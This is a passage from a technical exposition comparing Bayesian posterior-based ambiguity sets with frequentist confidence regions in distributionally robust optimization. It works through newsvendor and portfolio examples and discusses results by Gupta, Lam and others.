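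The shortfall is tiny in this example, but it is enough to rule out an optimal set. Gupta's proof uses the same uniform posterior. His formula for the quantile is valid only for more steeply tilted lines, but the quantile is not convex near the untilted line either, so his conclusion stands.

An analyst could skip the set and minimize the posterior quantile of the cost directly, which would give the tightest bound for each decision. But finding the best decision can be hard when the quantile is not convex. Using a convex set makes the bound somewhat looser but gives a problem that standard solvers can handle.

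### Constructing the sets

Each closed convex set corresponds to one support function, so an analyst can construct a set from an upper bound on $V$. If the bound is closed and convex and scales in proportion to $v$, it is the support function of a set with the guarantee. A tighter bound gives a smaller set.

The most general construction of Gupta uses the one-sided Chebyshev inequality: a random variable exceeds its mean by $k$ standard deviations or more with probability at most $1/(1+k^2)$. Setting this probability to $\varepsilon$ gives

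$$V(v) \;\le\; v^{\top}\mu_N + \sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}\,\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma_N v},$$

where $\mu_N$ and $\Sigma_N$ are the posterior mean and covariance. The right-hand side is the support function of an ellipsoid, which gives the set

$$\Theta_N = \Big\{\theta \in \Theta : (\theta-\mu_N)^{\top}\Sigma_N^{-1}(\theta-\mu_N) \le \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\Big\}.$$

The set's radius is 4.36 posterior standard deviations at $\varepsilon = 5\%$, whatever the number of parameters. To build the set, the analyst needs only the posterior mean and covariance, which she can estimate from Markov chain Monte Carlo draws. If the parameters satisfy a linear equation, as probabilities do, she drops the redundant one before inverting the covariance.

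Substituting the Dirichlet covariance into this ellipsoid gives a $\chi^2$ set:

$$\sum_{i=1}^d \frac{(\theta_i-\mu_{N,i})^2}{\mu_{N,i}} \;\le\; \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon(\tau_0+1)}.$$

Here $\tau_0$ is the total number of real and imaginary observations. The standard frequentist $\chi^2$ ball has the same form, but its right-hand side is $\chi^2_{d-1,1-\varepsilon}/N$, which grows with the number of outcomes.

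For Dirichlet posteriors, Gupta also derives a KL set, which exploits the exact shape of the distribution:

$$\sum_{i=1}^d \mu_{N,i}\ln\frac{\mu_{N,i}}{\theta_i} \;\le\; \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\tau_0}.$$

The proof writes each probability as $\theta_i = Y_i/\sum_j Y_j$, where the $Y_i$ are independent gamma variables with shape parameters $\tau_i$. Then $v^{\top}\theta \ge t$ exactly when $\sum_i (v_i-t)Y_i \ge 0$. Applying Markov's inequality to the exponential of this sum, divided by a free constant $\lambda > 0$, gives

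$$\Pr(v^{\top}\theta \ge t \,|\, \text{data}) \;\le\; \prod_{i=1}^d\Big(1-\frac{v_i-t}{\lambda}\Big)^{-\tau_i}.$$

By convex duality, the best choice of $\lambda$ turns the right-hand side into $e^{-\tau_0 K(t)}$, where $K(t)$ is the smallest KL divergence from the posterior mean $\mu_N$ to any distribution with $v^{\top}\theta \ge t$. If $t$ is the worst-case value of $v^{\top}\theta$ over the KL set, every such distribution has divergence at least $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\tau_0$, so the probability is at most $\varepsilon$, as the guarantee requires.

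These sets work for every sample size, and the optimization uses them only through their support functions. For a concave constraint, let $g_*(v,x) = \inf_\theta\{v^{\top}\theta - g(\theta,x)\}$. If some $v$ satisfies $\delta^*(v) \le g_*(v,x)$, then for every $\theta$ in the set

$$g(\theta,x) \;\le\; v^{\top}\theta - g_*(v,x) \;\le\; \delta^*(v) - g_*(v,x) \;\le\; 0,$$

so $x$ is robustly feasible. Under mild conditions the reverse also holds. The solver can therefore search for $x$ and $v$ together instead of checking every distribution in the set.

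### The smallest set with plenty of data

With a large sample, the obstacle to an optimal set disappears because the posterior becomes nearly normal. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which justified the normal approximation earlier, makes this precise. Suppose that the model family contains the true distribution, with parameter $\theta^*$, and that the model satisfies some regularity conditions besides those already given for $\theta^*$ and the prior. Then

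$$\sup_A \Big|\Pr\big(\sqrt N(\theta-\mu_N) \in A \,\big|\, \text{data}\big) - \Pr(\zeta \in A)\Big| \to 0,$$

where $\zeta$ is normal with mean zero and covariance $J(\theta^*)^{-1}$. The matrix $J(\theta^*)$ is the Fisher information, which for independent data measures how much one observation reveals about the parameter. The convergence is in probability over repeated samples. The limit does not depend on the prior, as long as it meets the conditions, and the observations need not be independent. The theorem also covers, for example, standard time-series models in which today's demand depends on yesterday's.

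For a normal posterior, the quantile in direction $v$ is the mean of $v^{\top}\theta$ plus $z_{1-\varepsilon}$ standard deviations, where $z_{1-\varepsilon}$ is the standard normal quantile:

$$V(v) \approx v^{\top}\mu_N + z_{1-\varepsilon}\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma_N v}.$$

This is convex in $v$, so a smallest set exists in the limit. It is the ellipsoid around the posterior mean with a radius of $z_{1-\varepsilon}$ posterior standard deviations, or 1.645 at $\varepsilon = 5\%$. Gupta divides distances by $\sqrt N$, so he writes the radius as $z_{1-\varepsilon}/\sqrt N$. He proves that, for any small $\kappa > 0$, with probability approaching one as data accumulate, the ellipsoid has the guarantee if its radius is multiplied by $1+\kappa$, and lies inside every other convex set with the guarantee if its radius is multiplied by $1-\kappa$.

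Neither statement applies at a fixed sample size. For the newsvendor's Beta(15,7) posterior, the formula gives an interval from 0.522 to 0.842, while the exact optimal interval is from 0.513 to 0.832. About 6% of the posterior probability lies below 0.522, so the formula's interval does not meet the guarantee at $\varepsilon = 5\%$.

The normal approximation may need a lot of data when there are many parameters. *A Bernstein-Von Mises Theorem for discrete probability distributions* (Boucheron, 2008) established normality for distributions over a finite number of outcomes when that number grows slowly enough with the sample. *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem* (Katsevich, 2023) relaxed this requirement. Up to constants and negligible terms, its bound on the difference between the posterior and the normal distribution is $\sqrt{n^2/(N\theta_{\min})}$, where $n$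 is the number of free probabilities, $N$ is the number of observations and $\theta_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest outcome. With 20 equally likely outcomes and 200 observations, this expression is about 6. The difference cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative here, but this does not show that the approximation is poor. The bound also covers every possible event, while the support-function condition involves only half-spaces.

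In models with infinitely many parameters, the theorem generally fails in this form. The half-space condition still holds, so an analyst can construct sets with the guarantee, but she loses the benchmark for judging their size.

### How much larger credible regions are

Gupta calls a set near-optimal if, with enough data, it fits inside the asymptotically optimal ellipsoid enlarged by a constant factor $\alpha$ that does not depend on the number of parameters. The factor may depend on $\varepsilon$. His general ellipsoid is near-optimal with

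$$\alpha = \frac{\sqrt{1/\varepsilon-1}}{z_{1-\varepsilon}},$$

which is 2.65 at $\varepsilon = 5\%$. For the KL set the factor is $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\varepsilon)}/z_{1-\varepsilon}$, or 1.49. His proof uses a radius with $\tau_0+2$ in place of $\tau_0$, a difference that disappears as data accumulate.

Credible regions cannot be near-optimal when the number of free parameters $r$ grows with $d$. With a normal posterior, a credible region that fitted inside an ellipsoid with a radius below $\sqrt{\chi^2_{r,1-\varepsilon}}$ standard deviations would hold less than its required share. It must therefore extend at least

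$$\frac{\sqrt{\chi^2_{r,1-\varepsilon}}}{z_{1-\varepsilon}}$$

times as far as the optimal set in at least one direction. The ratio grows like $\sqrt r$. With 20 outcomes, which leave 19 free probabilities, it is 3.34 at $\varepsilon = 5\%$.

A credible region of unusual shape could be small in most directions and large in only a few, but the usual $\varphi$-divergence balls are larger than the smaller set by the same ratio in every direction. If the analyst ignores the data and admits every distribution over the outcomes, the ratio grows at least as fast as $\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of observations.

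The mixture-weight boxes of Ma and colleagues are credible regions. Because an expected cost is linear in the mixture weights, a smaller set would be enough to guarantee each expected cost separately.

### Twenty outcomes and 200 observations

Suppose a vendor distinguishes 20 levels of demand, starts with a uniform prior and has 200 observations, ten at each level. Then $\tau_0 = 220$, and every level has a posterior mean probability of 5%. At $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the squared radius of Gupta's KL set is

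$$\frac{\ln 20}{220} \approx 0.0136, \qquad \text{against} \qquad \frac{\chi^2_{19,0.95}}{2\times 200} = \frac{30.14}{400} \approx 0.0754$$

for the usual rule. She considers stocking enough for every level except the highest and wants the probability of a stockout to be at most 10%. The decision passes if the highest probability that the set allows for the top level is at most 10%.

| Set around the posterior mean | Squared radius | Worst-case stockout probability |
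|---|---|---|
| KL, near-optimal radius | 0.0136 | 9.4% |
| χ², near-optimal radius | 0.0860 | 11.4% |
| χ², usual radius | 0.1507 | 13.5% |
| KL, usual radius | 0.0754 | 18.0% |

Only the near-optimal KL set allows her to carry less stock. The set is still conservative, since the exact 95% quantile of the stockout probability is about 7.6%. The squared KL radius would rise only to $\ln(20/0.05)/220 \approx 0.027$ if she wanted a joint guarantee for 20 separate constraints, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints.

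A sharper probability bound could remove much of the remaining conservatism. Belomestny, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *Sharp Deviations Bounds for Dirichlet Weighted Sums*, prove that the posterior probability of $v^{\top}\theta \ge t$ is close to the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $\sqrt{2\tau_0 K(t)}$, with the same $K(t)$ as above. They apply the result to learning algorithms, but it suggests a squared KL radius near $z_{1-\varepsilon}^2/(2\tau_0)$. For the vendor this is 0.0061, which puts the worst-case stockout probability at 7.8%. The theorem requires enough real and imaginary observations of both the highest-cost and the lowest-cost outcomes, and the number needed grows as the inverse square of the permitted relative error. The vendor's eleven per outcome may be too few.

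### Comparing sizes across risk levels

The table below, excerpted from Gupta, gives the size of each set relative to the asymptotically optimal one. A value of 2 means that, with a lot of data, the set extends twice as far from the centre as it needs to.

| Permitted risk ε | Near-optimal χ² set | Near-optimal KL set | Usual φ-divergence set, 3 outcomes | 10 outcomes | 20 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
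| 20% | 2.38 | 2.13 | 2.56 | 4.36 | 5.95 |
| 10% | 2.34 | 1.67 | 1.95 | 3.12 | 4.16 |
| 5% | 2.65 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 2.60 | 3.41 |
| 1% | 4.28 | 1.30 | 1.45 | 2.07 | 2.63 |
| 0.1% | 10.23 | 1.20 | 1.31 | 1.76 | 2.18 |

A near-optimal set can be larger than the usual φ-divergence set. At $\varepsilon = 5\%$ with three outcomes, the near-optimal χ² set has a relative size of 2.65, while the usual set has 1.70. With ten outcomes, the near-optimal set is still slightly larger. At $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$ with 20 outcomes, it is more than four times as large. The Chebyshev inequality has to hold for every possible distribution, so it is very loose for small risks when the posterior is nearly normal.

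The KL set does better, but the table overstates its advantage with few outcomes because the φ-divergence columns use a chi-square quantile with $d$ degrees of freedom instead of the usual $d-1$. With the correct quantile, the usual set has a relative size of 1.49 at three outcomes, exactly the same as the KL set, because the $1-\varepsilon$ quantile of a chi-square variable with two degrees of freedom is $2\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. With two outcomes the usual set is smaller than the KL set, at 1.19. The KL set is smaller than the usual set from four outcomes upward. The χ² set is smaller than the usual set from 12 outcomes upward at $\varepsilon = 5\%$, and from about 70 at $\varepsilon = 1\%$.

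In small samples, the KL set can also extend further than the usual χ² set in some directions. This happened in a simulated example with 15 outcomes and $\varepsilon = 10\%$ when there were fewer than 20 observations.

Even a near-optimal set often gives much more protection than the analyst requested. Suppose a decision only just satisfies a linear constraint in the worst case over the set. With a large sample and $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the posterior probability that the decision violates the true constraint is about 0.7% for the KL set and under 0.001% for the χ² set.

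The KL set leads to a harder optimization problem, so Gupta suggests replacing it in practice with a χ² set of the same radius. But near the centre the KL divergence is only about half the χ² sum, so the squared radius should be doubled. Without this correction, the χ² set extends $\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$ posterior standard deviations from the centre. In large samples, this is just enough for the guarantee at $\varepsilon = 5\%$ (1.73, with 1.645 required) but too small at $\varepsilon = 1\%$ (2.15, with 2.33 required).

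### How one convex constraint removes the saving

The half-space argument fails if $g$ is convex in $\theta$, because the violating parameters can then surround the set. Suppose the newsvendor wants to announce 0.6725 as her estimate of $q$, with a margin of error $x$, so that the constraint is $(q-0.6725)^2 \le x^2$. A margin of 0.16 is robustly feasible over her optimal interval, which runs from 0.513 to 0.832. But that interval holds only 90% of the posterior probability, so $q$ lies within the margin with probability 90% rather than 95%.

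With many parameters, the shortfall is much worse. Consider the constraint

$$(\theta-\mu_N)^{\top}\Sigma_N^{-1}(\theta-\mu_N) \le x^2,$$

which limits the distance of the true parameter from the posterior mean. The smallest robustly feasible $x$ is the distance to the farthest point of the set. Under a normal posterior with 19 free parameters, the KL set reaches out to about 2.45 standard deviations, and the probability that the true parameter lies within this distance is about 0.2%. For the guarantee to hold at level $\varepsilon$, some point of the set must be at least $\sqrt{\chi^2_{r,1-\varepsilon}}$ standard deviations from the centre. Any such set is at least as large, in some direction, as the ellipsoidal credible region.

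Gupta's Theorem 16 is a version of this result that measures distance from the true parameter instead of from the posterior mean. His proof assumes that the posterior mean approaches the true parameter faster than $1/\sqrt N$, but in ordinary models the error is exactly of order $1/\sqrt N$. Measuring from the posterior mean gives the same conclusion without this assumption.

The form in which an analyst writes a constraint can therefore determine which sets she can use. Gupta recommends formulations that are concave in $\theta$ and, where none exists, models with few parameters. In one of his examples, a retailer chooses which products to display, and customers choose among them according to unknown preference weights $\theta_j$. If product $j$ brings in revenue $r_j$, the expected revenue per customer from a display $A$ is

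$$\frac{\sum_{j\in A} r_j\theta_j}{1+\sum_{j\in A}\theta_j}.$$

Requiring this to be at least $t$ constrains a ratio of two unknown quantities. The denominator is always positive, so multiplying by it gives the equivalent requirement $\sum_{j\in A}(r_j-t)\theta_j \ge t$. For any fixed display and target, this requirement is linear in the weights, so the retailer can use the smaller set.

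## Are posterior-based sets more efficient than frequentist ones?

With many possible outcomes, Gupta's near-optimal sets are several times smaller than the usual φ-divergence balls, but their guarantee is different. It treats the parameter as random and protects each decision separately instead of all of them together. Protecting decisions separately accounts for nearly all of the reduction in size, and frequentist methods can do it too.

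### Protecting every decision at once

Gupta defines the frequentist feasibility guarantee at level $\varepsilon$ as

$$\Pr\big(g(\theta^*,x) \le 0 \text{ for every robustly feasible } x\big) \;\ge\; 1-\varepsilon \quad \text{for every possible true parameter } \theta^*.$$

The probability is over repeated samples from the distribution with parameter $\theta^*$. Because "for every robustly feasible $x$" is inside the probability, all decisions the set permits must be safe simultaneously in 95% of samples. In the posterior feasibility guarantee, the phrase is outside the probability, so the guarantee applies to each decision separately.

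Gupta uses the constraint $v^{\top}\theta \le t$, where the decision-maker chooses both $v$ and $t$, to show that a closed convex set with the frequentist guarantee must be a 95% confidence region (Theorem 14). Suppose a vendor quotes an upper limit on expected cost for every possible way $v$ of assigning costs to the demand levels. The lowest robustly feasible limit is the support function $\delta^*(v)$. The frequentist guarantee requires all these limits to be correct together in 95% of samples. A closed convex set consists of exactly those parameters with $v^{\top}\theta \le \delta^*(v)$ for every $v$, so the limits are all correct only if $\theta^*$ is in the set, which must therefore happen in 95% of samples.

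Any closed convex set with the frequentist guarantee for this one constraint function thus has it for every other constraint as well, so restricting attention to linear constraints does not allow a smaller set. By the same argument with posterior probabilities, a closed convex set that protects all of these decisions at once, given the data, must be a credible region.

Confidence regions are also about as large as credible regions. Let $r$ be the number of free parameters, and let $E$ be the asymptotically optimal ellipsoid enlarged by any factor below $\sqrt{\chi^2_{r,1-\varepsilon}}/z_{1-\varepsilon}$. By Gupta's Theorem 15, a confidence region has a positive probability of not fitting inside $E$ in large samples, and for a credible region this probability approaches one. The result for confidence regions is weaker because a rule could return a tiny set in 5% of samples and still be a 95%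 confidence region.

With 19 free parameters and $\varepsilon = 5\%$, an ellipsoid the size of Gupta's KL set (2.45 standard deviations) contains the true parameter in about 0.2% of samples. Any rule whose sets contain the true parameter in 95% of samples must therefore produce a set that extends beyond this ellipsoid in at least about 94.8% of samples.

### Decisions that use information outside the data

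One clear benefit of protecting all decisions at once is that it does not matter who chooses among them or why. The posterior feasibility guarantee does not always carry over to the chosen decision, but Gupta proves in Theorem 17 that it does if the choice is independent of the true parameter given the data.

His counterexample has a single unknown number $\theta$, with a normal posterior of mean $m$ and variance 1. At $\varepsilon = 5\%$ the optimal set is the interval $m \pm 1.645$. The decision-maker chooses $v$ between −1 and 1 and a number $t$, subject to $v\theta \le t$, and is indifferent among all feasible choices. If she takes either $v = 1$ and $t = m + 1.645$ or $v = -1$ and $t = -m + 1.645$, the constraint fails with posterior probability 5%. But if she makes the first choice whenever $\theta$ is above $m$ and the second whenever it is below, the constraint fails with probability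 10%.

The problem is much worse with many parameters. Suppose the vendor with 20 demand levels accepts any contract whose worst-case expected profit over her set is at least zero. If a supplier knows the true demand distribution and it lies outside her set, the supplier can offer a contract that she will accept but that loses her money on average. This is possible about 99.8% of the time with the KL set and a normal posterior, and 5% of the time with a 95% credible region.

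Gupta expects the condition to hold in most applications. It holds if the solver uses only the data, or if the robust problem has a unique solution. He gives an example where it fails, in which an analyst uses a second data set to choose between several equally good solutions. She can avoid this by including the second data set in the posterior before she builds the ambiguity set.

### How often the smaller sets fail in repeated samples

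Theorem 18 shows that Gupta's sets can also meet a frequentist standard. For each constraint, the probability over repeated samples that the robust decision violates it is at most $\varepsilon$ in the large-sample limit. The theorem requires the posterior to be asymptotically normal, the posterior mean to be close to the maximum-likelihood estimate (the parameter that makes the data most probable), and the constraints to be linear in $\theta$. The optimization problem with $\theta^*$ known must also have a unique solution.

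The proof relies on the robust decision converging to the unique best one as data accumulate, so only one direction $v$ matters for each constraint. Any set with the posterior feasibility guarantee eventually contains an ellipsoid with a radius of almost $z_{1-\varepsilon}$ posterior standard deviations. The constraint can then fail only if the posterior mean of $v^{\top}\theta$ is below the true value by more than that radius. In a fixed direction, the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate divided by its standard error is approximately standard normal, so an underestimate this large has probability about $\varepsilon$.

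Gupta considers linearity a mild requirement. An analyst can replace a concave constraint with a linear one, $v^{\top}\theta \le g_*(v,x)$, where $v$ is an additional decision variable, but then has to show that $v$ can be restricted to a bounded set.

The uniqueness condition can matter a lot. Suppose the vendor must choose one of 20 sites whose true average costs are all equal. Her estimates have independent normal errors with a standard error of 1. With a flat prior, the posterior for each site's cost is centred on the estimate, with a standard deviation of 1. Adding 1.645 to each estimate gives an upper bound on that site's cost that holds with posterior probability 95%. She chooses the site with the lowest bound.

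That bound is too low whenever the lowest of the 20 estimates is more than 1.645 below the true cost, which happens in $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$ of samples. But the posterior probability of failure is 5% in every sample. The two figures differ because a flat prior gives an exact tie between sites zero probability, whereas the repeated samples all come from a tie. This is another form of the optimizer's curse. She needs a margin of 2.80 to limit failures to 5% whichever site she picks, and the full confidence region would give her 5.60.

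If one site is cheaper than the others, she will eventually choose it in almost every sample, and the failure rate will fall to 5%. The amount of data this takes depends on how close the sites are in cost, and Theorem 18 gives no sample size.

### Frequentist balls that are just as small

The usual radius of a φ-divergence ball uses a chi-square quantile with $d-1$ degrees of freedom because the analyst is estimating $d-1$ free probabilities. But the expected cost of a given decision is only one unknown number. Lam (2016) shows in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* that one degree of freedom is then enough, without a prior.

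He first tested this on a newsvendor who orders 30 units, with demand following an exponential distribution with mean 20, rounded to $k$ levels up to 50. In each of 1,000 repetitions, he drew 30 observations and computed the lowest and highest expected cost over a likelihood ball (the reversed KL ball) with a nominal level of 95%. With the usual radius, the true expected cost lay between these two values in 99.6% of samples with five demand levels, and in all samples with ten or more. With the quantile for one degree of freedom, it lay between them in 94% to 96% of samples at every $k$.

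The smaller ball has a nominal coverage of 95%, but it contains the true distribution only about 57% of the time with five demand levels and a large sample, and never with continuous demand. Yet in Lam's continuous version of the test, the interval contained the true expected cost in 91.9% of samples of 20 observations and 94.5% of samples of 50.

Empirical likelihood, a method that Art Owen introduced in 1988, explains why this works:

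1. Give each observation a weight $w_i$, with weights that sum to one. The ball consists of all weightings with $-2\sum_i \ln(N w_i) \le \kappa$, where $\kappa$ fixes its radius.
2. For any candidate value of the expected cost, find the weighting that reproduces this value with the smallest $-2\sum_i \ln(N w_i)$.
3. Owen proved that for the true expected cost this smallest number is approximately a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom.
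4. If the number is at most $\kappa$, some weighting in the ball has the correct expected cost. The true expected cost then lies between the lowest and highest values over the ball.

The ball therefore has to contain some distribution with the correct expected cost for this decision, which need not be the true distribution.

In large samples, the highest expected cost over Lam's ball is approximately

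$$\hat h(x) + \sqrt{\kappa}\,\frac{\hat\sigma(x)}{\sqrt N},$$

where $\hat h(x)$ and $\hat\sigma(x)$ are the average and standard deviation of the observed costs. For a one-sided bound at 95%, $\kappa$ is the 90% quantile of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, or 2.71, so $\sqrt\kappa = 1.645$. The Bayesian calculation leads to the same margin. With a Dirichlet posterior, the standard deviation of the expected cost is close to $\hat\sigma(x)/\sqrt N$ in large samples, and the asymptotically optimal set adds 1.645 of these standard deviations.

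An analyst could also compute the formula directly, but $\hat\sigma(x)$ may not be convex in $x$ even when the cost is. The worst case over a ball of weightings is still convex in that case, which makes the problem easier to solve.

In the earlier example, the vendor has 20 demand levels, ten observations at each, and a decision that runs out of stock only at the highest level. Lam's one-sided ball has a squared radius of $2.71/400 \approx 0.0068$, half that of Gupta's KL set. The worst-case stockout probability over this ball is 7.9%, compared with 9.4% for the KL set. The exact frequentist upper bound for this decision is just under 8.5%. It excludes every stockout probability that would produce ten or fewer stockouts in 200 days less than 5% of the time.

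These frequentist bounds are tighter than Gupta's, but each applies more narrowly. Lam's radius is valid only in large samples, and the exact limit applies only to a single probability and a decision fixed in advance. The guarantee for Gupta's KL set holds at every sample size and for every concave constraint, if the vendor accepts the prior.

### The cost of choosing among many decisions

One degree of freedom is not enough if the vendor uses the data to choose her order. To cover all decisions at once, Lam replaces the quantile with a larger one, the 95% quantile of

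$$\sup_x G(x)^2,$$

where $G(x)$ is a random function with a standard normal distribution at each $x$. The correlation between $G(x_1)$ and $G(x_2)$ equals the correlation between the costs of the two decisions, which the analyst estimates from the data. Similar orders have nearly the same estimation error, so adding one of them to the list hardly changes the quantile. The method requires that the costs not vary too wildly across decisions. It is enough, for example, that a small change in the order changes the cost by at most a proportional amount, with a factor that has finite variance.

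Lam tested 20 order sizes with five demand levels and between 20 and 80 observations. He counted how often the intervals for all 20 sizes were correct at the same time.

| Quantile that sets the radius | Samples in which all 20 intervals were correct |
|---|---|
| Chi-square, 4 degrees of freedom (usual) | 98.3–98.9% |
| Chi-square, 1 degree of freedom | 85.6–86.8% |
| Lam's quantile for all decisions | 94.4–95.0% |

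With continuous demand, Lam's quantile gave 92.8% at 20 observations and between 93.6% and 95.7% at larger sample sizes.

The enlargement depends on how varied the decisions are. If their cost vectors cover every direction, the largest squared error over all of them, in standardized units, is a chi-square variable with $d-1$ degrees of freedom. Lam's ball then has the usual radius, as Theorem 14 requires. With 20 outcomes and $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the large-sample radii for one-sided bounds are:

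| What must hold together | Frequentist set | Bayesian set | Radius in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bound for one decision | Likelihood ball with one degree of freedom | Asymptotically optimal ellipsoid | 1.645 |
| The bounds for all linear constraints | Confidence region | Credible region | 5.49 |

The radius is the same for both kinds of statistics and depends only on what must hold together.

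Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, apply the same idea to the lowest achievable expected cost, which is again one number. The lowest and highest values of this optimum over a divergence ball form a confidence interval. They prove that in large samples its coverage is exactly the stated level, for general distributions and for problems with constrained decisions. Some of their results require a unique solution, as Gupta's Theorem 18 does. Earlier bounds by Lam and Zhou did not need uniqueness, but their coverage was not exact. If costs cannot be negative, the interval contains no negative values, whereas an interval based on the normal distribution may. Kuhn and colleagues add that intervals from empirical likelihood are typically asymmetric.

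### Gupta's portfolio simulations

Gupta compared his sets with their confidence-region versions at $\varepsilon = 10\%$ in the earlier simulation with 72 months of returns, where the CVaR for the worst tenth of months had to stay below 3%. Although the posterior guarantee does not cover repeated samples, portfolios from the near-optimal sets stayed within the limit in at least 90% of the 1,000 samples. Their expected returns were reasonably close to those of the sample-average portfolios and varied much less between samples.

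With 100 observations, the χ² and KL confidence-region sets both led to investing nothing in every sample. With 300, the χ² set did so in 51% of samples and the KL set in 81%. The near-optimal sets never did. At 300 observations, the squared radius is 0.146 for the confidence-region KL set, about 24 times the 0.0062 for the near-optimal KL set.

In a second simulation, Gupta fixed the sample at 300 observations and increased the number $d$ of past months that made up the true distribution. When $d$ was near 100, portfolios from the confidence-region sets had shrunk to almost nothing. The sample-average portfolios broke the risk limit more often as $d$ grew. Portfolios from the near-optimal sets kept the risk below 3% and earned a return fairly close to that of the sample-average portfolios. The results with 700 observations were similar.

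The main simulation favours the Bayesian approach in one respect. Gupta's uniform prior adds one imaginary observation of each month, which pulls the estimate toward the true distribution, where all 72 months are equally likely. This does not explain the gap between the near-optimal and confidence-region sets, because Gupta centred both on the posterior mean. The results were also much the same when he repeated the simulation with 36 market scenarios whose probabilities ranged from 0.8% to 10%.

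Gupta's simulations are good evidence that smaller sets do better than full confidence regions in this problem. They do not show that the smaller sets need to be Bayesian, because he did not test a frequentist ball with a reduced radius, such as Lam's.

### The back-test on real returns

Gupta also tested the methods on actual returns from March 1998 to December 2014. Each month he treated the previous 36 monthly returns as the only possible outcomes, built a portfolio and recorded its return the following month. He raised the CVaR limit to 6% because the confidence-region versions never invested at lower limits. For comparison, he included a portfolio divided equally among the 12 industries and a minimum-variance portfolio, scaling both down where necessary to meet the limit on past data.

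| Method | Average monthly return | CVaR (limit 6%) | Monthly turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal χ² set | 0.40% | 4.93% | 0.23 |
| Near-optimal KL set | 0.41% | 5.95% | 0.26 |
| χ² confidence region | −0.02% | 0.09% | 0.06 |
| KL confidence region | −0.04% | 0.05% | 0.03 |
| Sample average | 0.52% | 8.72% | 0.34 |
| Equal division | 0.59% | 7.94% | 0.03 |
| Minimum variance | 0.77% | 10.85% | 0.19 |

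Only the robust methods kept to the limit, and of these only the near-optimal sets earned a positive return. They stayed out of the market for long stretches when it was volatile, for example between 2002 and 2005, and lagged behind the sample average when prices rose strongly.

Some of the differences are too small to mean much. The back-test covers about 200 months, so each CVaR figure depends on about 20 of them, and the KL set's 5.95% could easily have been above 6%. The KL set's monthly returns had a standard deviation of 3.39%, so their average has a standard error of about 0.24 percentage points. The gap between 0.41% and 0.52% is well within that. The χ² set had the highest return per unit of CVaR (0.081), followed by equal division (0.074), minimum variance (0.071), the KL set (0.069) and the sample average (0.060).

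Although called uninformative, the prior also made the KL set smaller. If the 36 monthly returns are all different, each outcome occurs once, so the posterior mean equals the observed frequencies. But the prior adds 36 imaginary observations, which raises the total $\tau_0$ from 36 to 72 and halves the squared radius of the set.

### Credible and distribution-free radii for Wasserstein balls

The difference between the two approaches looks much larger for Wasserstein balls. *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) sets the radius of the ball from a credible region, whose size shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ with $n$ observations. If a small change in the parameter moves the distribution by a Wasserstein distance at most proportional to that change, a ball whose radius shrinks at the same rate will contain every distribution in the region.

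A distribution-free radius, chosen so that the set covers the true distribution without assuming a model family, shrinks only like $n^{-1/K}$ for $K > 2$ assets. With 25 assets, halving this radius takes $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) times as much data, while halving the credible radius takes four times as much.

Noguer i Alonso calls the credible radius a posterior calibration of the ball, as distinct from a distribution-free coverage radius. The credible radius measures how far the true distribution is likely to be from the estimate if the model family contains it. It does not certify that the ball contains the true distribution if returns behave differently, for example with more frequent crashes. The faster rate comes from assuming a model family with a fixed number of parameters. A frequentist who makes the same assumption can build the ball from a confidence region for $\theta$ and get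 the same rate.

Some bounds achieve this rate without a model family. Let $w$ be a portfolio and $\rho$ the radius of the ball. When the loss is linear in the returns and the Wasserstein distance uses ordinary Euclidean length, the worst expected loss over the ball is

$$\text{average observed loss} + \rho\,\|w\|.$$

This bounds the true expected loss of every portfolio at once if $\rho$ is at least the distance between the observed and true mean returns. For $K$ assets with uncorrelated returns of standard deviation $\sigma$, that distance is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{K/n}$, which shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ for any number of assets. A ball of this size usually does not contain the true distribution, but like Lam's, it is large enough for the bound to hold.

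An even smaller ball is enough to contain the posterior predictive distribution, which averages the model's distributions over the posterior. Suppose returns on one asset are normal with known standard deviation $\sigma$, and the investor has a flat prior on the mean and 60 months of data. The predictive distribution has the same mean as the fitted one, and its variance is $1 + 1/60$ times as large. The Wasserstein distance between them is about $0.007\sigma$, while the posterior standard deviation of the mean is $0.13\sigma$. Noguer i Alonso shows that in symmetric models this distance shrinks like $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt n$. A ball of radius $0.007\sigma$ would give almost no protection if the true mean were one or two posterior standard deviations below the estimate.

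In simulations with 10, 25 and 50 assets, portfolios that used the credible radius had a tail risk within 0.03 to 0.07 percentage points of those with the ideal radius, and did better than portfolios with a radius tuned on 24 months of held-out data. In a back-test on real data from 25 Dow Jones stocks, however, equal weighting and two standard methods of stabilizing the estimates had a higher return relative to risk than every distributional method, both before and after trading costs. Noguer i Alonso therefore claims only that the credible radius saves validation data and reduces turnover.

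## How does Bayesian distributionally robust optimization work?

Bayesian DRO puts a ball of distributions around each model in the posterior's support, then averages the worst cases over the posterior instead of taking a single one. Because the balls include distributions outside the model family, the method allows for errors in the family as well as in the parameter. Credible regions and Gupta's near-optimal sets contain only distributions from the family, so they protect only against a wrong parameter.

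### Bayesian risk optimization

Bayesian DRO extends a method that has no ambiguity set. In Bayesian risk optimization, which Shapiro and colleagues credit to Wu, Zhu and Zhou (2018), the analyst treats a decision's expected cost as a random quantity, because it depends on the unknown parameter. She summarizes its posterior distribution with a risk measure $\rho$ and chooses the decision with the lowest value:

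$$\min_x \; \rho_{\theta|\text{data}}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\theta}[G(x,\xi)]\big).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ is the expectation under $P_\theta$. The risk measure can be the average, the average plus a multiple of the variance, a quantile (the value at risk) or the CVaR.

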